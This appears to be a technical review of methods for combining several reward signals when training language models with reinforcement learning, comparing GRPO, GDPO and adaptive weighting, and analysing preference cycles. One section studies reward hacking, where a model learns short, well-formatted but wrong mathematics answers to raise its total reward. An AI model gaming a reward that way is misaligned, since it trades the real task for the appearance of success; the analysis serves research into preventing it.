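Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse these steps. Their method normalises each signal within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁(r₁ − mean of r₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − mean of rₙ)/σₙ.

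Here rₖ is the value of signal k, wₖ is its weight, and σₖ is its standard deviation in the group. A final step normalises the sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, so that updates don't grow with the number of signals. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Subtracting a mean shifts every answer in the group equally, so only the multipliers affect the order. Within one group, GDPO therefore ranks answers by a weighted sum, but the weights are wₖ/σₖ instead of wₖ. For the coding assistant's answers A to D, this gives:

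| Signal | Designer's weight | Spread in the group | Weight divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.6 | 0.27 | 2.23 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 0.07 | 2.83 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The four answers keep their order here, but a gain of 0.1 in clarity now makes up for a loss of 0.13 in tests, compared with 0.03 under the designer's weights. Clarity has this extra influence only because these four answers are about equally clear.

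### What GRPO loses

Liu and colleagues start with two answers and two pass-or-fail signals, so each answer totals 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the worse answer −0.71 and the better one +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. These figures use a standard deviation that divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of answers. GDPO gives ±0.71 when the better answer leads on one signal and ±1.41 when it leads on both, so the model learns more from the bigger difference. In this example, the two methods rank the answers identically and differ only in the size of the update.

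GRPO also separates these cases if it skips the division by the standard deviation, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. With more answers or more signals, however, GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values than either version of GRPO. Adding random noise would also raise this count, so a higher count isn't an improvement in itself.

One of the paper's examples mistakenly lists non-zero GDPO advantages for three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one signal and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's two scores add up to 1, so the signals have the same spread and their normalised values cancel. GDPO therefore also gives all three answers an advantage of zero.

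In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply the method to continuous scores for image captions. They prove that, with the other answers held fixed, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its signals. Any weighted sum aliases profiles with the same total in this way, which is a fault only if the designer didn't mean those profiles to be equal.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, propose the same normalisation for a different reason. In their training runs the format reward quickly reached its maximum, and they argue that it then dominated the total and diluted the accuracy signal. The format reward can do this only while it still varies between answers.

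### How another answer can reverse an order

Dividing by the group's spread has a drawback that Liu and colleagues don't discuss, and the calculations below are not from their paper. In this example, two signals have equal weights, the answers A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and D = (0, 0) are fixed, and a fourth answer, C, varies.

| Answer | GDPO advantage if C = (0, 1) | GDPO advantage if C = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
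| A | +0.73 | +0.42 |
| B | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| C | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| D | −1.58 | −1.58 |

If C = (0, 1), one of the four answers passes the first signal and two pass the second. The first signal has the smaller spread (0.43 against 0.50), so it gets the larger multiplier, and A outranks B. If C = (1, 0), the spreads swap and B outranks A, even though neither answer has changed. GRPO gives A and B the same advantage, +0.58, in both groups.

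The reversal can also happen without the tie. If the first signal has weight 1.1 and the second has weight 1, the plain sum puts A ahead, 1.1 to 1, whatever C is. GDPO also puts A ahead if C = (0, 1), 0.91 to 0.36, but it puts B ahead if C = (1, 0), 0.63 to 0.52.

The order of two answers also depends on a third in the illustration that Ye and colleagues use to show the benefit of normalising first. They fix two answers at (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), with totals of 1.05 and 1.00, and vary the third. If the third is (1.0, 0.5), normalising each signal ranks the first answer, which has the higher total, above the second. If the third is (0.5, 1.0), the order reverses.

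GRPO can't do this, because within any group its advantages keep the order of the designer's sum.

### Groups of two

With only two answers, normalising a signal removes all information about the size of the gap. The better answer gets the same positive number whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10, and the worse one gets its negative. Adding these numbers with weights is a weighted majority vote, and it can produce the circles that Condorcet found in elections. Take three answers with three equally weighted signals:

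X = (2, 1, 0), Y = (1, 0, 2), Z = (0, 2, 1).

X beats Y on the first two signals, Y beats Z on the first and third, and Z beats X on the last two. In groups of two, GDPO would therefore favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The plain sum is 3 for each answer, so GRPO treats them as equal. Raising X's first signal to 2.1 would put X ahead under the plain sum, but the preferences under GDPO would still form the same cycle.

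This circle needs signals with more than two possible values. If every signal is 0 or 1, all the gaps are the same size, so the vote agrees with the weighted sum and can't produce a circle. A single group of three or more can't contain a circle either, because all its answers share one set of multipliers, so inconsistency appears only between groups. If X, Y and Z are in the same group, all three signals have the same spread and the answers tie.

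### How much this matters at usual group sizes

For pass-or-fail signals, group size limits how far GDPO can move the designer's exchange rate. In an even-sized group of G answers, a signal that varies at all has a spread between √(G − 1)/G, when one answer differs from the rest, and 1/2, when half pass. Dividing the larger limit by the smaller gives the largest factor by which GDPO can raise or lower the exchange rate. Liu and colleagues used groups of 4 and 16, and the DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.

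| Answers in the group | Largest factor |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 4.03 |

If one signal has three times the weight of another, the order of two answers that differ only on these signals can reverse in a group of 64, but not in groups of 16 or fewer. Reversals are therefore a risk mainly when the weights are fairly close and almost all answers pass, or almost all fail, one of the signals.

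Suppose correctness has weight 1 and format 0.6, and eight answers in a group of 16 are correct. If 14 answers have the right format, a correct but badly formatted answer still outranks a wrong but well-formatted one. If 15 do, the order reverses, with the correct but badly formatted answer getting −1.32 and the wrong but well-formatted ones −0.85. When the model formats 90% of its answers properly, about 27% of groups have exactly 14 well-formatted answers and 33% have exactly 15, so the order often depends on chance.

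Scores on a continuous signal can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If clarity scores in a group differ by only a hundredth of a point, dividing by their spread makes those differences count as much as large differences in another signal.

A reversal in one group may do little harm, because training averages over many groups. Larger groups also make each signal's measured spread more reliable. But that spread depends on the prompt and the current policy, so the trade-off between signals differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the model learns.

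### GDPO in training

In their first set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with four answers per prompt and five runs of each method. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. On a standard test, the smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of its outputs that were correctly formatted was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The larger model's average accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO.

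A model trained using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation learned to call the right tools but scored 0% on format. Preserving more distinct advantage values is therefore not enough to make training work.

The tool-calling comparison doesn't show that the extra distinctions caused the improvement. Correctness has a range six times as wide as format, so normalising the signals separately also raises the relative weight of format. A GRPO run with a higher weight on format would have tested this simpler explanation.

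The second task was competition mathematics, with 16 answers per prompt. A correct answer earned 1, and any answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
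| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though no model became more accurate than it was before training. Answers became much shorter, with a smaller loss of accuracy than under GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier benchmarks, for example 85.2% against 84.3% for the Qwen3 model on AMC problems, so the paper's claim that GDPO is consistently better is a little too strong.

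The training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show what Liu and colleagues call a partial collapse. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered. With GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch became much longer. With GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

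GDPO's better control of length may come from the change in how much length counts relative to correctness. Suppose that eight of 16 answers are correct and only one, which is also correct, is too long. GRPO gives that answer the same total as a wrong answer of acceptable length. GDPO gives it −2.87 and the wrong answer −0.74, because a failure that is rare in the group gets a heavy penalty. This helps to eliminate the last few overlong answers, but GDPO can also score a correct answer far below a wrong one.

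### When lowering a weight has little effect

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering the weight on length would make the 7-billion-parameter model favour correctness, with the weight on correctness kept at 1. They repeated the test with a gate, giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the length limit.

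| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, even with a weight of 0.25 on the length reward, only 4 to 5% of answers were overlong, compared with 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write shorter answers much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems. A weight affects the outcome only where the two signals conflict. If the model can shorten an answer without making it wrong, any positive weight favours doing so.

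GRPO also has a problem with hard prompts. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length. A weight of 0.25 then gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. This can't fully explain why lowering the weight had little effect, because lowering it also had little effect with GDPO, which keeps the weight in such groups.

The gate worked better because a wrong answer could no longer receive any reward for being short. It also rules out order reversals. Only three profiles remain: wrong (0, 0), correct but too long (1, 0), and correct and short (1, 1). Each dominates the one before it, so every set of positive weights ranks them in the same order. GRPO and GDPO then differ only in the size of the advantages, so this comparison is cleaner than the one without the gate.

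With the gate and equal weights, GDPO was 4.4 points more accurate than GRPO on AIME and had fewer overlong answers. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 brought GRPO within a point of GDPO's accuracy, but half its answers were then too long. Liu and colleagues say that changing the weights has more predictable effects with the gate. For GDPO, though, nearly all the change in length came from lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75, the first reduction.

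A third task, programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. Models trained on all three signals with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests. On one benchmark, CodeContests, GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 3.9% to 2.5% and the share of overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8%.

### A rising reward with falling accuracy

A signal that is easy to score well on can also pull the model away from its main task. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, each scored from 0 to 1. The length reward stayed at 1 for answers of up to 2,800 tokens, then fell gradually to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

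Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together therefore rose by about 0.70, more than four times the drop in accuracy. The typical answer became short, well formatted and wrong, with the profile (0, 1, 1).

Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. In their account, the easy signals improve first, and answers that satisfy only those signals come to dominate the samples, leaving too few correct answers for the algorithm to learn from. The accuracy figures show how quickly this could happen. If every prompt had the average success rate, 9% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at step 35, and 47% at step 40.

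Equal weights also give a correct but badly formatted answer no advantage over the shortcut. If its length is acceptable, such an answer scores (1, 0, 1) and totals 2, the same as the shortcut's (0, 1, 1). Many answers must have been correct but badly formatted before training, when the model solved 86% of the problems in MATH-500 but used the required format on only 48%.

The ranking behind this failure is consistent, because each answer gets a single total and totals can't form a cycle. A correct, well-formatted, short answer (1, 1, 1) scores 3, a wrong answer that is well formatted and short (0, 1, 1) scores 2, and a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long (1, 0, 0) scores 1. The ranking is unwanted because it puts the wrong answer above a correct one. It still puts the correct, well-formatted, short answer first, so the model's failure to learn to produce that answer is also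 partly a failure of learning.

Other results in the same paper support this. With the same equal weights, the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, so fixed weights alone don't explain the whole drop. The PPO model also learned the format much less well, so it may have avoided the shortcut by responding less to the format reward.

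### Weights that respond to progress

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each signal it keeps a moving average μ, a moving estimate of the spread σ, and the latest change in the average, Δ. It combines them into three factors:

- shortfall: softplus(kₛ × (mean of all the averages − μ))
- volatility: 1 + λσ/(μ + ε)
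- progress: softplus(−kₚΔ)

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is always positive and rises with x. A signal's factors are therefore large when the signal lags behind the others, varies a lot relative to its level, or is getting worse. AMRP multiplies the three factors and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

Suppose three pass-or-fail signals have steady averages of 0.10 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. With the settings used for mathematics (kₛ = 5 and λ = 1), the weights are about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. The shortcut (0, 1, 1) then scores 0.13, compared with 2 under equal weights, and a correct but untidy and overlong answer (1, 0, 0) scores 2.87, compared with 1.

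Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with fixed equal weights on three kinds of task, using GRPO. Each cell shows the score out of 100, first with fixed weights and then with AMRP.

| Task and model | Correctness | Average of all signals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 37.53 → 60.72 | 75.35 → 66.75 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 15.87 → 18.60 | 70.49 → 70.97 |
| Answers with citations, Qwen3-4B | 38.38 → 43.70 | 51.03 → 59.13 |
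| Answers with citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.42 → 65.72 | 59.21 → 75.56 |
| Open-ended requests, Qwen3-4B | 77.23 → 77.94 | 78.92 → 79.50 |
| Open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.03 → 79.74 | 81.01 → 81.55 |

Correctness rose in every case, but for Qwen3 on mathematics the average over all signals fell by 8.6 points. The model reasoned for longer and hit the token limit more often, which lowered its format score from 94 to 70 and its length score from 94 to 69. Fixed weighting therefore gave the better result under the equal weights the designer started with. AMRP is better only if correctness matters more than the other two signals, as it surely does in mathematics, but the equal weights didn't reflect that priority.

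The gains on open-ended requests are small, and they were measured with the same reward model that guided the training. Yuan and colleagues explain that the model's ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise and fall together, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

Most of the results come from single runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. Removing the progress factor lowered Qwen3's mathematics accuracy from 60.7% to 57.1%, yet this factor barely changes the weights. It rises by only about 7% even if a batch scores 0.2 below a signal's moving average. Random variation between runs could explain much of the 3.6-point drop, but it is less likely to explain the 23-point gap between AMRP and fixed weights.

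A designer can also set the priority directly through fixed weights. Weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others gave 45.9% accuracy, better than equal weights but well below AMRP. Using those weights as a lasting bias within AMRP gave 60.2%, no better than AMRP without the bias. Combining AMRP with GDPO gave 57.2%, better than GDPO alone but no better than AMRP with GRPO.

### Rankings that change between steps

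At any one step, adaptive weights produce an ordinary weighted sum, so the ranking is transitive. The ranking may change at a later step, as in the example with weights of 2.87 and 0.07, where two profiles swap order. The argument that a fixed score can't produce circular preferences therefore applies within each step but not across the whole run.

A circle can arise over time if a rule lowers the weight on whichever signal is currently highest. In this invented example, the profiles are again X = (2, 1, 0), Y = (1, 0, 2) and Z = (0, 2, 1), and the policy moves to the best profile before each change of weights.

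| Weights | X | Y | Z | Best | Its highest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | **1.2** | 0.8 | 1.0 | X | first |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **1.2** | Z | second |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.8 | Y | third |

After the third row, the rule lowers the weight on the third signal and the cycle restarts at the first row. The policy goes from X to Z to Y and back to X, and each move raises the reward by 0.4 under the weights used at the time. Under equal weights, all three profiles have the same score, so none of these moves is an improvement.

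Real training is usually less abrupt, because AMRP uses moving averages and the policy changes only a little at each step. A policy that produced X, Y and Z equally often would average 1 on every signal, so the rule would leave the weights unchanged. Yuan and colleagues report no such circling.

Changing the weights during training also makes the reward curve harder to read. In the run with fixed weights, the rise from 1.445 to 1.973 meant the model was improving at what the formula measured. With adaptive weights, the same answers can score higher later in training because the formula has changed. Designers can avoid this confusion by plotting each signal separately, along with a total that uses one fixed set of weights.

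GDPO also changes its effective weights, but it raises the multiplier on signals with little variation, whereas AMRP mainly raises the weight on signals with low averages. Suppose accuracy and format are pass-or-fail signals averaging 0.10 and 0.95 in a large group. GDPO's multipliers would be about 3.3 for accuracy and 4.6 for format, so format would count for more. AMRP would give accuracy 43 times the weight of format.

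### Training without labels

In some training methods, a signal depends on the other answers in the group even before normalisation. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, train models on mathematics problems without giving them the solutions. The model writes seven answers to each problem. An answer's first signal is the share of the seven that reach the same final result, and its second measures how confident the model was in its choice of tokens. An answer of 12 gets a higher agreement score when four of the other answers are also 12 than when none are.

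Training on agreement or confidence alone led to collapse. When Joarder and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on agreement, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140. The model wrote long texts that all ended in the same answer. When they trained it on confidence, it wrote short, repetitive templates, and its accuracy reached 0% by step 200.

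Combining the two signals with GDPO's normalisation kept accuracy between 65% and 73% until step 200. Each signal made the other harder to exploit, but accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The run that did not collapse also penalised changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the model's loss of variety, and its accuracy was still 64.9% at step 340.

A separate comparison kept the penalty and varied only the order of normalising and adding. Normalising each signal first gave a peak accuracy of 73.0% on GSM8K, and adding first gave 69.4%. The signals have very different scales, and when Joarder and colleagues added them first, confidence had about ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement. GDPO corrected this unintended imbalance, which a designer could also correct by rescaling the signals once before training. Each method was trained only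 once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Combining signals early or late

In robot control, a designer can also keep the signals separate for longer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk in a style that a user can adjust through five weights: low energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The policy receives these weights as an input. The researchers compared three points at which to combine the signals:

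- **Reward:** add the weighted rewards, then train one network to predict the total.
- **Advantage:** train a separate prediction for each reward, compute separate advantages, then add them.
- **Loss:** keep the advantages separate until PPO has limited the size of each one's update, then add the results.

An advantage is a linear function of the rewards, so the updates from adding rewards and adding advantages can differ only because of prediction errors, clipping or normalisation.

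Huang and colleagues raised one style weight at a time and measured the change in that style and the unintended changes in the other four. They ran the test in two simulation frameworks, with three training runs for each method.

| Framework and method | Intended change | Unintended change | Range of trade-offs covered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.761 |
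| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.414 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.238 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.298 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.290 | 0.858 |

Combining the signals at a later stage reduced unintended changes in both frameworks. Compared with combining them earlier, it covered a much narrower range of trade-offs in ProtoMotions but a wider range in MimicKit, and the experiments don't isolate the reason for this difference. A fourth method, tested only in ProtoMotions, adjusted the updates for different signals when they conflicted and performed much like the other methods that combine signals late.

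The ProtoMotions result partly reflects weaker control. Combining advantages reduced unintended changes by 62%, but it also reduced intended changes by 49% and nearly halved the reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed. The MimicKit result is better evidence that keeping the signals separate for longer makes the weights more precise, because unintended changes were about 13% lower with late combination while the task reward was almost the same for all three methods.

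## What preference cycles do to training

If a judge prefers answer x to y, y to z and z to x, each answer loses to another. If these are the only answers, none is best, so a learning algorithm that follows the judge's preferences has no answer to settle on. A cycle among weak answers may do no harm, because a fourth answer that beats all three is still the best. Voting theorists call an answer that beats every other a Condorcet winner, and the problems below arise when there isn't one.

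Suppose the algorithm scores each answer by its average margin against answers from the current policy, where the margin is 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. With any judge, this score averages zero over the policy's own answers, because the policy is as likely to produce x and then y as y and then x, and the two margins cancel. A policy's win rate against itself therefore stays at 50% whether training is improving the policy or moving it through a cycle.

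### One update, and the ones after it

Exponential weighting, a common model of such training, multiplies each answer's probability by exp(step size × margin) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, the first update on the cycle is:

| Answer | Probability | Average margin | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | 1.105 | 0.54 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.741 | 0.22 |
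| z | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 1.221 | 0.24 |

The most common answer, x, gains a little because y, which it beats, is more common than z. But z gains more because it beats x. After the update, z is more common than y, so x now has a negative margin and starts to become less common. Later updates continue around the cycle.

| Updates | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | **0.54** | 0.22 | 0.24 |
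| 3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | **0.45** |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.65** |
| 9 | 0.06 | **0.75** | 0.19 |
| 14 | **0.79** | 0.19 | 0.02 |

As each answer becomes common, the answer that beats it gains probability and takes over. The swings also grow, because each update moves the policy further from an even mixture, where the product of the three probabilities is largest. The three margins always add up to zero, so an update leaves this product unchanged before rescaling. Unless the policy is already an even mixture, rescaling then divides each probability by a number greater than 1, which lowers the product. Here it falls from 0.030 to 0.003 over 14 updates. A smaller step slows the movement away from the even mixture but doesn't stop it.

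### When repeated training settles

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a more realistic loop. They study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. In each round, developers sample answers, collect comparisons between them and train the next policy. A penalty keeps the new policy close to a reference policy. The update is

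new probability of answer i ∝ reference probability of i × exp(β × win rate of i against the sampled answers).

Three settings control it:

- β sets the strength of the update. A larger β means a weaker penalty for leaving the reference.
- α sets how closely the reference follows the current policy. At 0 the reference is fixed, and at 1 it is the current policy itself.
- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source.

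For a three-answer cycle in which each winner wins with probability ½ + a, and with an even mixture as both the fixed reference and the fixed source, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around that mixture if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

They also prove that, for any set of preferences, the policy converges if

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P is the table of win probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the most that the table, with ½ subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. For the three-answer cycle it equals a√3. If each winner wins 90% of the time, so that a = 0.4, the two conditions give these limits:

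| α | Convergence guaranteed if βλ is below | Oscillation if βλ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.89 | 4.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.89 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

Between the two limits, a policy that starts close to the even mixture returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover other starting points. The earlier example corresponds to α = 1, λ = 1, β = 2 and a = ½, so it had to oscillate.

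Developers can stabilise the loop by lowering any of the three settings, but each change also weakens learning from preferences that contain no cycle. Under the update rule, once the policy settles, the log-odds between two answers have moved from the fixed reference by β/(1 − α) times the difference in their win rates. If that difference is 0.1 and β is 1, the better answer's odds against the other are 2.7 times their reference value when α is 0.9, but only 1.11 times when α is 0. Lowering λ instead means that fewer comparisons involve answers the current model would write.

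Without cycles, high settings lead to collapse instead of oscillation. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, where an answer beats one ranked far below it at least as often as it beats one ranked just below it. With α = 1, under slightly stricter conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on the top answer. That may suit a task with one right answer, but it removes variety from creative writing.

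The experiments apply the formula to preference tables and don't train a language model. Each table compares four answers to a prompt from the HelpSteer dataset, which scores every answer on several attributes. For each pair of answers, one attribute was picked at random and the difference in scores was converted into a win probability. Changing the attribute from pair to pair can itself create cycles. Of the resulting tables, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive. On the cyclic tables, larger α or βλ produced larger swings on average, but the size of the swings varied widely between tables.

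### Scoring against a fixed reference

The chase occurs because the opponents change with the policy. A designer can stop it by scoring every answer by its win rate against the same fixed set of reference answers. Each answer then has one number that doesn't depend on the current policy, so the ranking is transitive even if the judge's verdicts form a cycle. But the ranking now depends on the reference. In the cycle of x, y and z, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win gives:

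| Reference answers | x | y | z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All x | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | z, x, y |
| All y | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | x, y, z |
| All z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | y, z, x |
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all tied |

The choice of reference answers can change which answer scores highest even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A ranks first in pairwise comparisons, but against an even mixture of the three, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.63, because B beats C much more often than A does. If 90% of the reference answers are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, A scores highest again.

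Chen and colleagues show that for some transitive preferences, the choice of reference can put the best answer in any place except last. If the preferences are strongly transitive, every reference gives the right order. For any Condorcet winner, some reference ranks it first, but the references in their proof contain more of the better answers, so a designer who doesn't yet know which answers are better can't construct such a reference directly.

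When a scalar reward model is fitted to cyclic preferences, its ranking can depend on which pairs were compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the example of a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the training data contain only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fitted reward ranks A first. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first.

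### The case for removing cycles

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes cycles to random errors by the judge. It assumes that the answers have a true order and that each verdict is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. At least one verdict in any cycle must then be wrong, and the pattern of cycles helps to locate the error.

A wrong verdict between two answers five places apart in the true order forms a three-answer cycle with any answer between them if the judge gets the other two comparisons right, which has probability p². If p is 0.9, the four answers in between produce 3.2 such cycles on average. A correct verdict over the same distance forms a cycle with an answer in between only if both other verdicts are wrong, so it produces 0.04 cycles on average. Removing the verdicts that take part in the most cycles should therefore remove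 mainly errors, and the most damaging ones. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly also reduces noise, but it doesn't use the information in the cycles.

The argument doesn't help with neighbouring answers. If the judge's only mistake is to reverse two neighbours, its verdicts still form a consistent ranking, so no cycle reveals the error.

Liu and colleagues measure a judge's Cycle Incidence Rate, the percentage of prompts for which its verdicts on four answers contain a cycle. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A low rate doesn't imply an accurate judge. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, one judging prompt gave a rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 76.8%, while another gave 6.7% and 85.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious judging prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form a cycle.

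The method looks for an order that contradicts few verdicts, drops the verdicts that contradict it, and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge makes one mistake, preferring D to A. Win rates then tie A with B and C with D. Dropping the mistaken verdict gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the order. But finding the best set of verdicts to drop is slow for large groups, so the method uses a quick approximation. In this example, A and B each have two wins and one loss, so the approximation could rank B first and discard the correct verdict that A is better than B.

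The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after training Qwen3-14B with GRPO. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| How training used the judge's verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rates from all verdicts | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal of verdicts | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
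| Removal of verdicts that contradict the chosen order | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain over win rates was 1.3 points, about twice its standard error. With Qwen3-8B and another training algorithm, GSPO, the gain was 0.6 points, about equal to its standard error. In a further comparison on Qwen3-14B, the method scored higher than win rates under all four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so a small benefit seems likely.

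That benefit is harder to attribute to the removal of cycles. Without ties, standard HodgeRank gives scores proportional to wins minus losses. After GRPO's normalisation, these scores produce the same advantages as win rates, yet the two methods differ by 0.9 points in the table. Differences between runs, or in how the methods handle ties, can therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the reported gain. The paper also reports two results for its own method with the same judge prompt, 52.9 and 51.8.

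The assumption of a true order matters most when the cycle is symmetrical. In the cycle of x, y and z, each answer has one win and one loss. Win rates give all three an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The removal method has to choose arbitrarily which answer to put first. If it puts x first, it drops z's win over x and scores the answers 1, 0 and −1. If the judge's preferences really were cyclic, training follows a ranking that the judge never expressed.

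### The case for keeping them

Suppose 40% of users rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Pásztor and colleagues use groups like these, as Condorcet did, to show how a cycle can arise without anyone making a mistake. Asking more people would confirm the cycle. Dropping the preference with the smallest majority, C over A, would break the cycle but override 60% of users.

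With no best answer to find, training can look for a mixture of answers that no rival beats on average. Such a mixture is a von Neumann winner. In this example it gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against A, it wins

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5

of the comparisons, and it also wins half of them against B and against C. When a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer, so the method still finds a best answer if there is one.

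A von Neumann winner always exists because of the minimax theorem. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best average result a player can guarantee with a mixture is the same whether that player chooses first or second. Here both players choose from the same answers, so that result is a 50% win rate.

Pásztor and colleagues object that a mixture is unsuitable where users need consistent answers. It may also serve individuals badly, since someone who ranks A first gets another answer half the time in this example. They propose training a leader to commit to one answer and a follower to improve on it. The leader would choose A, whose worst defeat is the narrowest, and the follower would answer with C. If a dissatisfied user keeps asking, the follower's answers go round the cycle, so the user sees all three within three attempts. When the three groups are equal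 in size, three independent draws from the von Neumann winner include the user's favourite only 70% of the time.

In a test on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the preference model favoured the follower's answer over the leader's 60.5% of the time, but using the follower requires generating a second answer. The leader alone tied with a model trained by an existing method for finding the von Neumann winner.

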